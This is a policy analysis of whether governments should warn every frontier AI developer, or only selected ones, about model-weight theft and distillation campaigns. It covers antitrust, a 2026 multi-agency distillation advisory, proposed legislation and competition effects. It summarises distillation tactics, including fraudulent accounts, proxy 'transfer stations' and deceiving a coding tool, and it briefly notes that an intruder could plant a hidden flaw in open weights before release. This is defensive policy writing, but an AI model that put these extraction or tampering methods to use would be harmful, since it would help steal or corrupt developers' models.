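Antitrust law makes companies nervous about an industry body because its members compete. Rivals that exchange prices or plans can keep prices high without agreeing to do so. A one-way warning from a government raises little antitrust concern, but a warning is most useful when the recipients then discuss what they have each found.

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said jointly that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Congress included an antitrust exemption for such sharing in the 2015 information sharing law. Together, the statement and the exemption cover most of what developers would want to exchange about a break-in.

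Distillation is harder to warn about because the evidence comes from customer accounts. Suppose Firm A finds 500 accounts that share a payment card and send nearly identical questions. If it gives Firm B the card's details and a description of the questions, it shares only narrow security information. If it also shares how much each account spent and which features it used, Firm B learns something about Firm A's prices and demand. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that official guidance left out information that affects prices or reveals business details. It argues that this gap has made AI companies cautious, since fighting distillation may mean sharing a lot of user data.

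Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that developers were still sharing only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The article's author, who works at the Law Reform Institute, thinks courts would probably allow narrow exchanges under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But lawyers would have to judge each exchange separately, and by the time they finish it may be too late to block the accounts.

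Some of this uncertainty is new. The two agencies published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in late 2024, according to a separate Just Security article. The article also quotes a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that cautious company lawyers were unlikely to allow any significant cooperation without guidance or a legal safe harbour. That prediction seems a little too pessimistic, since six companies' lawyers accepted the Forum's agreement a few months after the guidelines were withdrawn. But they kept its scope narrow, roughly as the Institute would have expected.

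The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the FTC for a new statement, modelled on the one from 2014, covering distillation and other AI security risks. It also wants Congress to add a safe harbour to a pending bill on distillation or to the next renewal of the 2015 law. In June Meserole asked for clear guidance on antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

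Neither agency appears to have answered. The closest they have come is a general inquiry, opened in February 2026, before the reports about distillation. They asked for public comments to help write new guidelines on when rivals may work together, including when they may share data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026). New guidelines would help, but customers and competitors could still bring antitrust cases. A safe harbour from Congress could stop those as well.

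When the threat is theft of model weights, antitrust is a fairly weak reason not to use an industry body. If the Forum passed on a government warning about contractor accounts, and members replied with the hostile addresses they had found, the exchange would be close to what the 2014 statement and the 2015 law were meant to cover. The 2014 statement would still stand if the law lapsed again.

### What a body adds, and who controls it

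An industry body can withhold a victim's name, but with only six members, the others could often work it out. The body could make guessing harder by not revealing whether the victim was a member, or by waiting and describing several incidents together. But a delayed warning comes too late if the thief is already moving on to the next developer.

Masking probably helps more when the information comes from a company. Firm C might never tell seven competitors about a break-in, but it might tell a neutral analyst who had promised not to name it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that companies need ways to share such information with one another as well as with the government, Axios reported. Firm C could trust the analyst only if a strict rule barred the body's board members, who work for Firm C's rivals, from asking who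 the victim was.

Vetting is also cheaper through an industry body. If two or three of its analysts held clearances, they could read the original intelligence report, ask the agency questions, and write a version that engineers could use. ECS providers played a similar role for their customers. An analyst who knew how developers organise their training clusters might write a better warning than an intelligence officer.

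An industry body could also protect developers from retaliation by officials. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a developer might reasonably worry that criticising the government would lead officials to withhold warnings from it. An official who wanted to exclude one member would have to persuade the body to do so, and the other members would have a reason to object because they could be next. But an angry official could still stop sharing warnings with the body altogether, or brief favoured companies separately.

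The same arrangement could let established developers set the entry test, decide who passes it, and receive government warnings that a newer rival does not. This could happen even if they intended no harm, because a safety requirement that seems sensible to six large companies, each with a policy team, might take a start-up a year to meet.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for frontier developers, which spend far more on computing than any plausible membership fee. It could matter more for a company with a small but unusually good model, or a supplier that has passwords to a developer's systems. The Forum's criteria require three years of financial support but don't specify an amount. Waiving fees might not bring in many more firms, since most eligible contractors didn't join the Pentagon's free programme.

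The body could reduce both problems by keeping its warning list separate from its membership. A developer would sign the confidentiality terms and name a security contact, but wouldn't have to pay fees, join workshops or adopt the members' views on safety. In its February 2026 update, the Forum said it planned a trial of voluntary sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. It is unclear whether the trial has begun, and the Forum would presumably still choose which companies to invite. An agency could remove that choice by giving the body warnings only if it agreed to pass them to every developer that met a published definition.

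## The case for warning every frontier developer

An agency can reach every developer without an industry body by writing to them all or publishing the warning. Few people have argued for warning every developer about weight theft. But in 2026 the government came close to doing this for distillation, so there is now some evidence of how it works.

Attackers need a lot of time and money to find a way into a frontier developer, but much less to try the same method at a second one. If a group copied Firm C's weights through a contractor's account, it already knows which staffing firms supply AI laboratories and what access their contractors get. Its obvious next step is to try contractors at the other seven developers. Warning all eight on the same day could stop the method from working at any of them.

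The harm to the public also depends very little on which firm lost the model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found fast-improving autonomous hacking abilities in both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If criminals stole either model and used it against a hospital, the harm to the hospital would be the same whether or not the developer had held a facility clearance.

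Warning only the three cleared firms also leaves a thief five unwarned developers to choose from. A thief who wants one frontier model, and thinks the eight developers' models are about equally good, needs only one developer to be unprepared. The distillation record suggests that such groups don't stop at one developer, so the others may still be at risk even if a group that has Firm C's weights would gain little from stealing a second, similar model.

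### Six distillers and their targets

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies published NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They marked it CLEAR, so anyone could read it and pass it on. It accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It also lists the models that each company used:

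| Chinese company | American developers it distilled (at least) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, Google |
| StepFun | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Z.AI | Anthropic, OpenAI |

All six companies targeted more than one developer. The agencies think the companies wanted the best features of each model, which would explain why one wasn't enough. Two of the six distilled xAI's models. xAI doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so a warning sent only through the Forum would have missed it.

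The methods also transferred easily between developers. The Chinese companies bought access through cloud providers, resellers that strip details about the user, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". If a developer blocked one route, their software switched to another. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for its own software work and tried to trick the tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

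The agencies recommended three immediate actions:

1. Look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that hit their usage limit at once or single subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large business.
2. Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
3. Compare evidence with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, since each sees only part of a campaign.

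The second is an odd measure to publish, because the six companies can read it too and, according to the advisory, already test answers for signs of such countermeasures. This countermeasure could also give worse answers to honest customers whose heavy use looks suspicious. The third is probably the most useful. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", but thought sharing information among laboratories could help (O'Brien, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, 2026).

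The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, or got the dates wrong. The inconsistency does little to weaken the broader accusation, but far fewer readers could have caught it if the agencies had put it in a classified briefing for three firms instead of a public document.

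### From the first complaints to the advisory

The advisory came roughly seven months after the main company complaints. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*. OpenAI wrote to Congress about DeepSeek the same month. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had already said in early 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

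On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Just Security quotes the office's promise to share information on large-scale distillation with "U.S. AI companies", including "the tactics employed and actors involved". The office also promised to help companies coordinate, to develop best practices with them, and to explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

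This promise is the nearest thing to an official rule covering all developers, since it doesn't depend on a clearance, a contract or a partnership. But it covers distillation, not break-ins, and "U.S. AI companies" could mean eight firms or several thousand. It is also a statement of policy, so a developer that heard nothing would have no obvious way to enforce it. President Biden's 2024 memorandum made a similar promise. Officials said it directed agencies to give "AI developers" timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information, The Record reported, but Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026.

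NSTM-4 named no distillers. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The full advisory followed about seven weeks later.

Distillation continued while the agencies prepared their advisory. By mid-2026, according to the advisory, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released that spring. An earlier advisory might not have prevented this, since OpenAI had been complaining about distillation for months and was presumably already looking for it. A developer with less experience of Chinese distillers might have benefited more from an earlier warning.

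It is also hard to tell whether the advisory had much effect. Zhou's newsletter *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced a function that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated. Later that month, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) described Chinese developers as under real pressure. But new American restrictions on chips came at about the same time, and American developers had their own reasons to tighten security.

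### Why a secret theft of weights is harder

The distillation advisory shows that agencies can warn every developer at once, in some detail, but the conditions were fairly easy. The victims had found out first, from their own customer accounts, and Just Security reported that three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had gone public. The agencies therefore didn't have to hide the victims' identities and had less need than usual to hide how they knew. They added a view across several companies and named three distillers that Anthropic hadn't accused in February. With Firm C, the agency knows before the victim does, perhaps from a single informant, so every detail it publishes puts that person at risk.

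Speed also matters more for weight theft than for distillation. A distiller needs a steady supply of answers, so a warning that comes seven months late can still help a developer block later queries. A thief can copy a model's weights in a few hours and have no reason to come back. If three agencies took until autumn to agree on the text of a warning, the group that stole Firm C's weights in March could have tried all seven other firms by then.

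A third difference is that distillers can use the same tricks against nearly every developer, because developers all sell access to their models in much the same way. Break-in methods vary more. If the hackers exploited a flaw in software that Firm C wrote for itself, the other seven would learn very little from a warning. But if they used a contractor supplied by a firm that also works for four other laboratories, those four need to know the same day. The case for warning everyone about stolen weights is therefore strongest when other developers have the same weakness and the agency knows how the thief got in, which it may not learn from an intercepted boast.

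### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered making some of this sharing permanent. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, with an amendment that moved most of the tasks the bill had given the State Department to the Commerce Department.

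As introduced, the bill has one provision on private sharing, section 4(f), which would have Commerce set up a way for owners of closed-source models to tell it about distillation "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially" but doesn't require Commerce to tell them anything in return. Developers would learn from the government mainly through two public documents: a list of the foreign companies responsible and a report on best practices due within 210 days. Officials could not publish an owner's confidential information in either document without the owner's permission.

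The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a cost estimate for the committee's version, describes a stronger duty, under which Commerce would have to share threat information with American owners of AI models. The committee may have changed the bill, or the budget analysts may have read section 4(f) as a two-way exchange. Just Security similarly wrote that sharing would "presumably" go both ways. But IAPS, writing after the committee vote, reports only the amendment that moved tasks between departments. A firm that wanted to rely on the bill for warnings would want the duty spelled out.

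The bill probably wouldn't have helped Firm C anyway. Its findings mention model weights, but its definition of a "model extraction attack" concerns querying a model through fraudulent accounts, or in breach of access controls or terms of use. A hacker who breaks into a server and copies the weights isn't querying the model. Firm C would have to depend on the 2015 information sharing law, which covers break-ins but gives nobody a right to a warning.

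The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Just Security suggested in the spring that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. If the proposal doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Two later bills take other approaches. In October Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which Johnson describes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026). The bill would have the federal standards agency, NIST, define a distillation attack and publish voluntary guidance for any developer on preventing one. A July proposal would let AI companies coordinate on security with less fear of antitrust law, but they would have to notify the Justice Department in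 writing before acting together, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). That requirement could be awkward if an intruder were still inside the network.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

A rule that the government warn every frontier developer needs a published definition of "frontier developer". Legislators have already written several, though to decide who owes safety duties rather than who gets warnings. Those in the state and European laws start from the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

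California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have stricter duties. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two thresholds and is due to take effect in January 2027.

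The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this presumption. The European Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same designation because of its abilities.

A set of 10,000 AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American one in about 290.

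Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models, also has a threshold, but officials have classified it. An agency could use a secret threshold to choose whom to warn, but a start-up couldn't know whether to expect warnings, and outsiders couldn't check whether the agency treated similar companies alike.

Here is how four invented developers would fare, assuming that all of them offer their models in the United States and Europe:

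| Developer | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Order 14409 | Model Theft Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco start-up, closed model, 6 × 10²⁵ operations | No | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Paris company, closed model, 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
| American company that publishes its weights, 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Chinese company, closed model, 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |

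Both state laws count operations, so they would leave out the start-up if its engineers found a way to match the best models with half the computing, even though that method would be especially worth stealing. Low revenue wouldn't exclude it, because the $500 million test affects only the stricter duties. An agency that used the "large" category for its mailing list, however, would leave out many more young companies.

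The Paris company meets every published computing threshold but falls outside NSTM-4's promise to "U.S. AI companies" and the Model Theft Act, which protects only owners who are "United States persons". These exclusions are hard to reconcile with an argument based on harm to the public, since someone could use a model stolen in Paris to attack an American hospital as easily as one stolen in the United States. An American agency could ask its French counterpart to pass on a warning, and the September advisory did call for sharing information with allied nations. The company could also read that advisory.

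A warning is less valuable to a company that releases its models' weights, because nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. But the company's next model is secret until release, and an intruder who altered the files before publication could plant a hidden flaw in every copy. The Model Theft Act as introduced covers such a company only if it also has a closed model. The advisory is less strict about the distinction between open and closed models, since it lists GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, among the models that Moonshot AI distilled.

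None of the computing thresholds has a nationality test, so an agency that used one by itself could send a private warning about distillation to a Chinese company that was doing the distilling. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made this more likely, because it also covered models made by distilling a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

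A warning list would therefore need an exclusion, which could use the Model Theft Act's definition of an "entity of concern". The definition covers foreign companies based in China or Russia, or with an ultimate parent there. That test is blunt, but much easier to apply than a judgement about each company's loyalties. Excluding these companies slightly weakens the argument from public harm, because a criminal gang could steal dangerous weights from a Chinese developer too.

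A warning list can reasonably cover more companies than a regulation, because an unnecessary warning mostly takes up an hour of somebody's reading time, plus any added risk of a leak, while unnecessary regulation can take a small company months of work. An agency could start from the EU's computing threshold, add companies whose models are better than their computing suggests, and exclude companies controlled from hostile states. EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model crosses that threshold, and requires the Commission to publish a list of such models, which would save the agency some of the work of finding them.

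### Whether a warning for everyone is too vague to use

A warning sent to every developer has to be safe for the least trusted one to read, so the agency will cut anything that could expose its source. The result may be like the sanitised warning about Firm C, which left a developer with 4,000 daily logs to check.

The September advisory is a partial answer. It named companies, products and patterns of use, and a developer could start looking for those patterns the same day. But the agencies could include that detail because the victims had already spoken publicly, which victims usually won't have done when weights are stolen.

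A stronger answer is that vagueness makes it much harder to detect past thefts than to prevent new ones. A developer needs dates, account names and addresses to find a theft that has already happened, but to prevent the next one it mostly needs to know the method. A security chief who hears only that a foreign group is getting into AI laboratories through contractors can require contractors to log in with a physical security key, and remove cluster access from those who don't need it. Prevention is the main reason to warn the seven developers that probably haven't lost anything.

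The agency can also send different messages to different developers. It could give Firm C all the detail it can release, tell cleared staff at other developers the name of the staffing firm, and describe the method to everybody. The general warning then only has to be better than no warning. But it has to be rare, because a developer that received one every week would soon treat them like the stale indicators that the government sent to network providers.

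### Whether weaker firms could act on it

Some developers on a wide list would have only a few security staff. A start-up with four can't search a year of logs in a weekend and has little chance of keeping out a determined foreign intelligence service for long.

A developer with weak defences could still take some quick, inexpensive steps after a warning. It could suspend contractors' access for a week, or move finished weights it isn't using onto offline machines. It could also ask its cloud host to limit how much data leaves the cluster, which wouldn't stop a patient thief but would give staff more time to notice the theft. The review of the 2011 pilot with defence contractors found that companies with weaker defences gained the most from government help, presumably because they had the most left to fix.

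A company's resources are also a poor predictor of whether it will act. Microsoft had far more money and staff than any start-up when Operation Aurora revealed the attackers' interest in login systems, and it still did too little. An agency that warned only companies it considered capable would have ranked Microsoft near the top.

The objection is stronger when a small developer needs help responding. Memorandum 11 offers technical support only through partnerships, and CISA has lost many of the people who might have helped developers outside them. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Model Theft Act's sharing platforms and reports to cost about $7 million a year and take the equivalent of five full-time employees. Five people could keep a website of threat indicators up to date, but they couldn't search a start-up's logs on its behalf.

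## Whether selective warnings distort competition

When an agency warns only some developers, it gives them information that their competitors lack. They might lose fewer models to thieves, learn that a rival's model was stolen, or look more trustworthy to customers. Selective warning could also change how every developer behaves, because each has a reason to please the officials who decide whom to warn.

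### Losing fewer models

Suppose hackers are entering AI laboratories through contractors' accounts. Firm A, one of the three cleared firms in the running example, gets a warning and closes the route. Firm D gets no warning, and the hackers steal its model weights.

The theft of Firm D's model helps Firm A less than it might seem, because Firm D still has the model and can keep selling it. If a foreign company uses the stolen copy to offer a cheap rival service, it will take customers from Firm A too. The losses that fall only on Firm D are mostly the cost of investigating and the delay to its next model while staff deal with the break-in.

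The advantage would be large only if the warning stopped a theft that would otherwise have succeeded and would have hurt the victim much more than its competitors. A theft could hurt Firm D that much more if its lead rested on an unusual model design and the thief published the weights, since every rival could then study them.

Share prices suggest that ordinary cyberattacks do little lasting damage. *HACKED*, a study of a large international sample of companies, found that share returns fell by 0.25 per cent on the day after an attack, and that the effect reversed in about two weeks. For a company worth $400 billion, that is a temporary loss of $1 billion. The falls were larger after severe attacks, which might well include the theft of a frontier model.

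### Knowing about a rival's theft

An executive at Firm A who learns that hackers have copied Firm C's weights could use the news in several ways. The sales team could hint to a bank that Firm C has security problems. Recruiters could approach Firm C's engineers while they are under strain from the theft. If Firm C is a listed company, someone could sell its shares before the theft becomes public.

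This matters much only if the warning identifies the victim, reaches people outside the security team while the theft is still secret, and concerns something customers care about. A bank mainly wants to know whether its own data are safe. A general-purpose model's weights don't normally include a customer's files, though the bank might wonder what else the hackers took.

Keeping the news inside the security team is hard. A security chief would probably report a threat this serious to the chief executive, who can't forget it when making decisions about prices, hiring and acquisitions.

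*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a dispute over a similar problem in January 2003. Next Generation Software Services, a security firm, accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing the firm's reports of software flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. The firm cut its ties with CERT.

### Looking officially approved

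A place on a government's warning list could work as free advertising. The effect would be large only if customers knew who was on the list and treated membership as a sign of good security. They would often be wrong, since a partnership under Memorandum 11 requires only willingness, but a purchasing department choosing between two similar models might not check what membership requires.

The effect is probably small for now, because no agency appears to have published a list of its partners. It could also work in reverse abroad, where closeness to the NSA might lead some customers to buy elsewhere.

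### Staying on good terms with officials

A developer that relies on government warnings has a reason to keep officials happy. The pressure would be strong if the warnings were valuable, the developer couldn't get the same information elsewhere, and officials could drop a company without explaining why. Memorandum 11 does give officials that power, but the value of the warnings is less certain because earlier programmes sent out many stale indicators.

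The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, describes the partnerships as voluntary. Legally they are, but a developer may not feel free to refuse if it could lose warnings about foreign spies by doing so.

The memorandum's rule on ending contracts adds to the pressure. One policy behind that rule, as the White House published it, is that AI developed or used by national security agencies must not "embed ideological bias". A developer unsure how officials would interpret that phrase might change how its model answers political questions as a precaution. The 2015 information sharing law's provision on trading indicators doesn't address favours of this kind.

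If developers dropped limits on military use, like the ones Anthropic kept, to protect their access to warnings, customers who wanted a more independent supplier would also have fewer to choose from.

### What two economic models predict

The closest work in economics is about rival firms that share security information with each other. Two models from the early 2000s make very different predictions about close competitors.

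Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two firms, each protecting one set of information. In their model, a firm can reduce its chance of a breach by spending more on security or by learning from the other firm's spending. A breach costs its victim a fixed amount and doesn't affect the other firm's profits.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared information replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million on security without sharing, and each then passes on half of what it learns. Each now spends about $6.7 million and receives information worth about $3.3 million from the other, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

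But each firm does better by breaking the agreement. If one firm stops sharing, the other must again spend $10 million. The firm that stopped still gets half the benefit of that spending, so it needs to spend only $5 million itself. Without some reward for sharing, the model predicts that both firms will share nothing.

In other versions, sharing can make a firm more or less secure. In one numerical example, sharing reduces a firm's best level of spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units and slightly raises its chance of a breach, from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the added risk costs it.

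Gordon and colleagues deliberately left any gain from a rival's misfortune out of their analysis. They note that a firm that profits from a rival's breach has a further reason not to share information. Their prediction that firms will stay silent should therefore hold more strongly for close rivals, such as two developers selling similar models to the same customers.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached nearly the opposite conclusion by including competition on price. In their model, two firms first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. If a firm shares, news of its breaches might leak and put off its customers. But sharing also makes customers more confident in the other firm, which can then raise its price. That allows the firm that shared to raise its own price too. When the products are close substitutes, price competition is strong and both firms gain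 more from easing it, so close rivals share the most.

The result holds only if sharing increases demand for the other firm's product. If sharing reduces that demand, the model predicts no sharing. The result for close rivals also requires that one firm's security spending not take too many customers from the other. AI developers probably do not meet these conditions, because customers choose AI models largely on ability and price and may never hear that a developer shares threat information. But six developers do share information through the Frontier Model Forum, so predicting no sharing at all would be too pessimistic.

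Both models cover sharing between two firms, so they include neither warnings from a state nor a third firm that gets nothing. But it is easy to replace one firm in Gordon and colleagues' model with an agency. In the simplest version, a warning worth $2 million of security spending would leave the recipient no more secure but save it $2 million, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

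The advantage is larger if the firm couldn't have bought the same protection itself. In another of their examples, a firm that would lose 100 units in a breach spends 9 units without outside information and has a 10 per cent chance of a breach. If it receives outside information worth 3 units, it spends only 4, and its chance of a breach falls to 5 per cent. A report from an informant inside a hacking group is probably more like this case.

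Even if every developer received the same warnings, larger ones might benefit more. Gal-Or and Ghose found that larger firms gain more from investing in security and sharing information, because the benefit grows with sales.

### Heartbleed and the companies that heard late

Real cases of unequal notice mostly involve software flaws. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that websites around the world used to encrypt traffic. OpenSSL announced it on 7 April 2014, but some companies had known for days or weeks, according to a timeline in the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*.

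| Company | What it did or when it heard | Time before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Had written a fix by 21 March | 17 days |
| CloudFlare | Fixed its servers on 31 March | 7 days |
| Akamai | Fixed its servers on 4 April | 3 days |
| Red Hat | Heard late on 6 April | Less than a day |
| Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Twitter, Yahoo | Heard with the public | None |

Google told OpenSSL about the vulnerability on 1 April and said it had already notified some infrastructure providers in confidence, but would not name them. Some of Yahoo's services remained vulnerable for up to 48 hours after the announcement.

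A Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. A message from the centre, in Openwall (2014), an archive of security mailing lists, explains that Codenomicon told nobody else and that the centre passed the details only to OpenSSL. The one government body known to have handled the report therefore treated the competing companies alike, and the unequal notice came through private contacts. (Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years, which the NSA denied.)

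Several people complained. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, called Google "very selfish" and said it had leaked the news to its friends. A member of Debian, which distributes a free operating system, wrote in another Openwall (2014) message that it was normal for people close to the affected projects to know early, but criticised how the disclosure was handled. Debian's team was still trying to find out how serious the flaw was while it prepared its updates.

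Others defended Google. Patrick Gray, a security analyst, thought it was reasonable for the company to fix its own servers before telling anyone else. Casey Ellis, who runs a company that rewards people for finding flaws, said that leaving the servers unfixed would have been irresponsible to Google's users, though he thought the choice of who else to tell could have been better.

There is some evidence that companies used their head start as advertising. On the day of the announcement, CloudFlare published a blog post saying it had already protected its customers. Gary Stock, a former NSA analyst, praised Google for not going out of its way to capitalise on the flaw "as some other players did".

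No study appears to have measured whether the companies that heard about Heartbleed early gained at the expense of those that heard late. The closest, *Intruder Alert?* (Janze, 2017), examined 4,147 stocks from 43 countries and found a delayed fall in share prices that varied by industry. That suggests investors cared about Heartbleed, but a difference between industries can't show whether Akamai did better than Yahoo because it heard three days earlier.

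Bill Buchanan, a professor at Edinburgh Napier University, also suspected insider trading. Shares in several large technology companies fell by 3 to 10 per cent shortly before the news spread widely and then recovered, according to The Independent's *Heartbleed bug may have caused insider trading, says web security expert*. Buchanan suggested that insiders with early warning might have sold shares and planned to buy them back. The evidence is weak because Google's shares were among those that fell, although Google had already fixed the bug, and prices had recovered by the time most investors heard about it.

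A later case is closer to selective warning among direct competitors. In June 2017 Intel learned of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor chips. Digital Journal reported that Intel shared details with the largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while many smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws only when the public did, in January 2018. Tech Wire Asia's *Spectre & Meltdown highlight tech industry’s disparities* argued that early notice had gone to the companies that bought the most chips.

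The smaller companies had to fix their systems with unreliable patches and incomplete information. An executive at one of them, Packet, said it had been "playing catch up". Packet, Scaleway, OVH and others set up a shared chat channel to help each other, and Amazon's cloud business later joined, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre*. It is unclear whether any of the smaller companies lost customers as a result.

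These cases show that companies resent unequal notice and that it can leave some of them exposed for longer. A typical threat warning probably has less effect, because hackers who got into Firm C through a contractor may never try Firm D, whereas every company running the faulty software or chips had the flaw.

### Limits in procurement, securities and state aid law

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for American government purchasing, is meant to stop bidders from winning contracts through information their rivals lack. Section 9.505 has long given two examples of an unfair competitive advantage. One is proprietary information that a bidder got from an official without proper authorisation. The other is information about how the government will choose the winner, if it would help the bidder and isn't available to all competitors.

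An authorised threat warning doesn't normally fit either example. But if the Pentagon briefed Firm A on a hacking group's methods, then asked developers to bid for an AI service that can resist those methods, Firm A could design its bid around the briefing. A rival could reasonably complain, and the contracting officer could respond by giving the same information to every bidder with the necessary clearance.

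Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), which compares the old and new texts, shows that the section survived the government's 2025 rewrite of the FAR. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) has required Pentagon contracting officers to use the rewritten part since 17 February 2026.

A more explicit rule does not yet exist. Agencies proposed one in 2011, withdrew it in 2021, and later proposed another (Federal Register, 2025). The second proposal would have listed unequal access to information as a source of unfair competitive advantage, according to *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. The rewrite of Part 3, where the rule would have gone, left it out, though the council in charge plans to issue a policy later, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*.

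Insider-trading law limits what recipients can do more strictly. It covers material information, meaning information a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a person can commit fraud by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, even without working for the company whose shares they trade. An executive at Firm A who promised to keep a warning secret and then sold Firm C's shares could therefore be liable.

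The law might also cover trades in other companies. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a drug company employee, liable for buying options in a competitor after learning confidentially that his own employer was about to be bought. An executive who knew about Firm C's theft might likewise break the law by buying shares in a developer likely to win Firm C's customers. An agency can strengthen any later case by getting a written promise of confidentiality, because an unexpected phone call may not create a clear duty. However, insider-trading law does not stop a salesperson from using the news to win a contract.

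EU state aid law restricts help that a member state gives to particular companies if it distorts competition and affects trade between member states. It doesn't apply to an American agency. If a French agency warned one Paris developer and left out another, the excluded company would have to show that the warning gave its rival an economic advantage through state resources. The restrictions generally don't cover aid of up to €300,000 per company over three years, and a warning by phone is surely worth less than that. Free staff vetting and data-centre protection for one developer might be worth more. Even then, the EU treaty allows a government to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

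The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation covers help from other governments, including free services. But it treats subsidies of up to €4 million over three years as unlikely to distort competition, so an ordinary American warning would be a very weak basis for a case.

### What an excluded developer could do in court

An American developer that sued to force an agency to warn it would probably lose. Under Section 7(c), Memorandum 11 creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and Executive Order 14409 has a similar clause. The 2015 information sharing law doesn't create such a right either.

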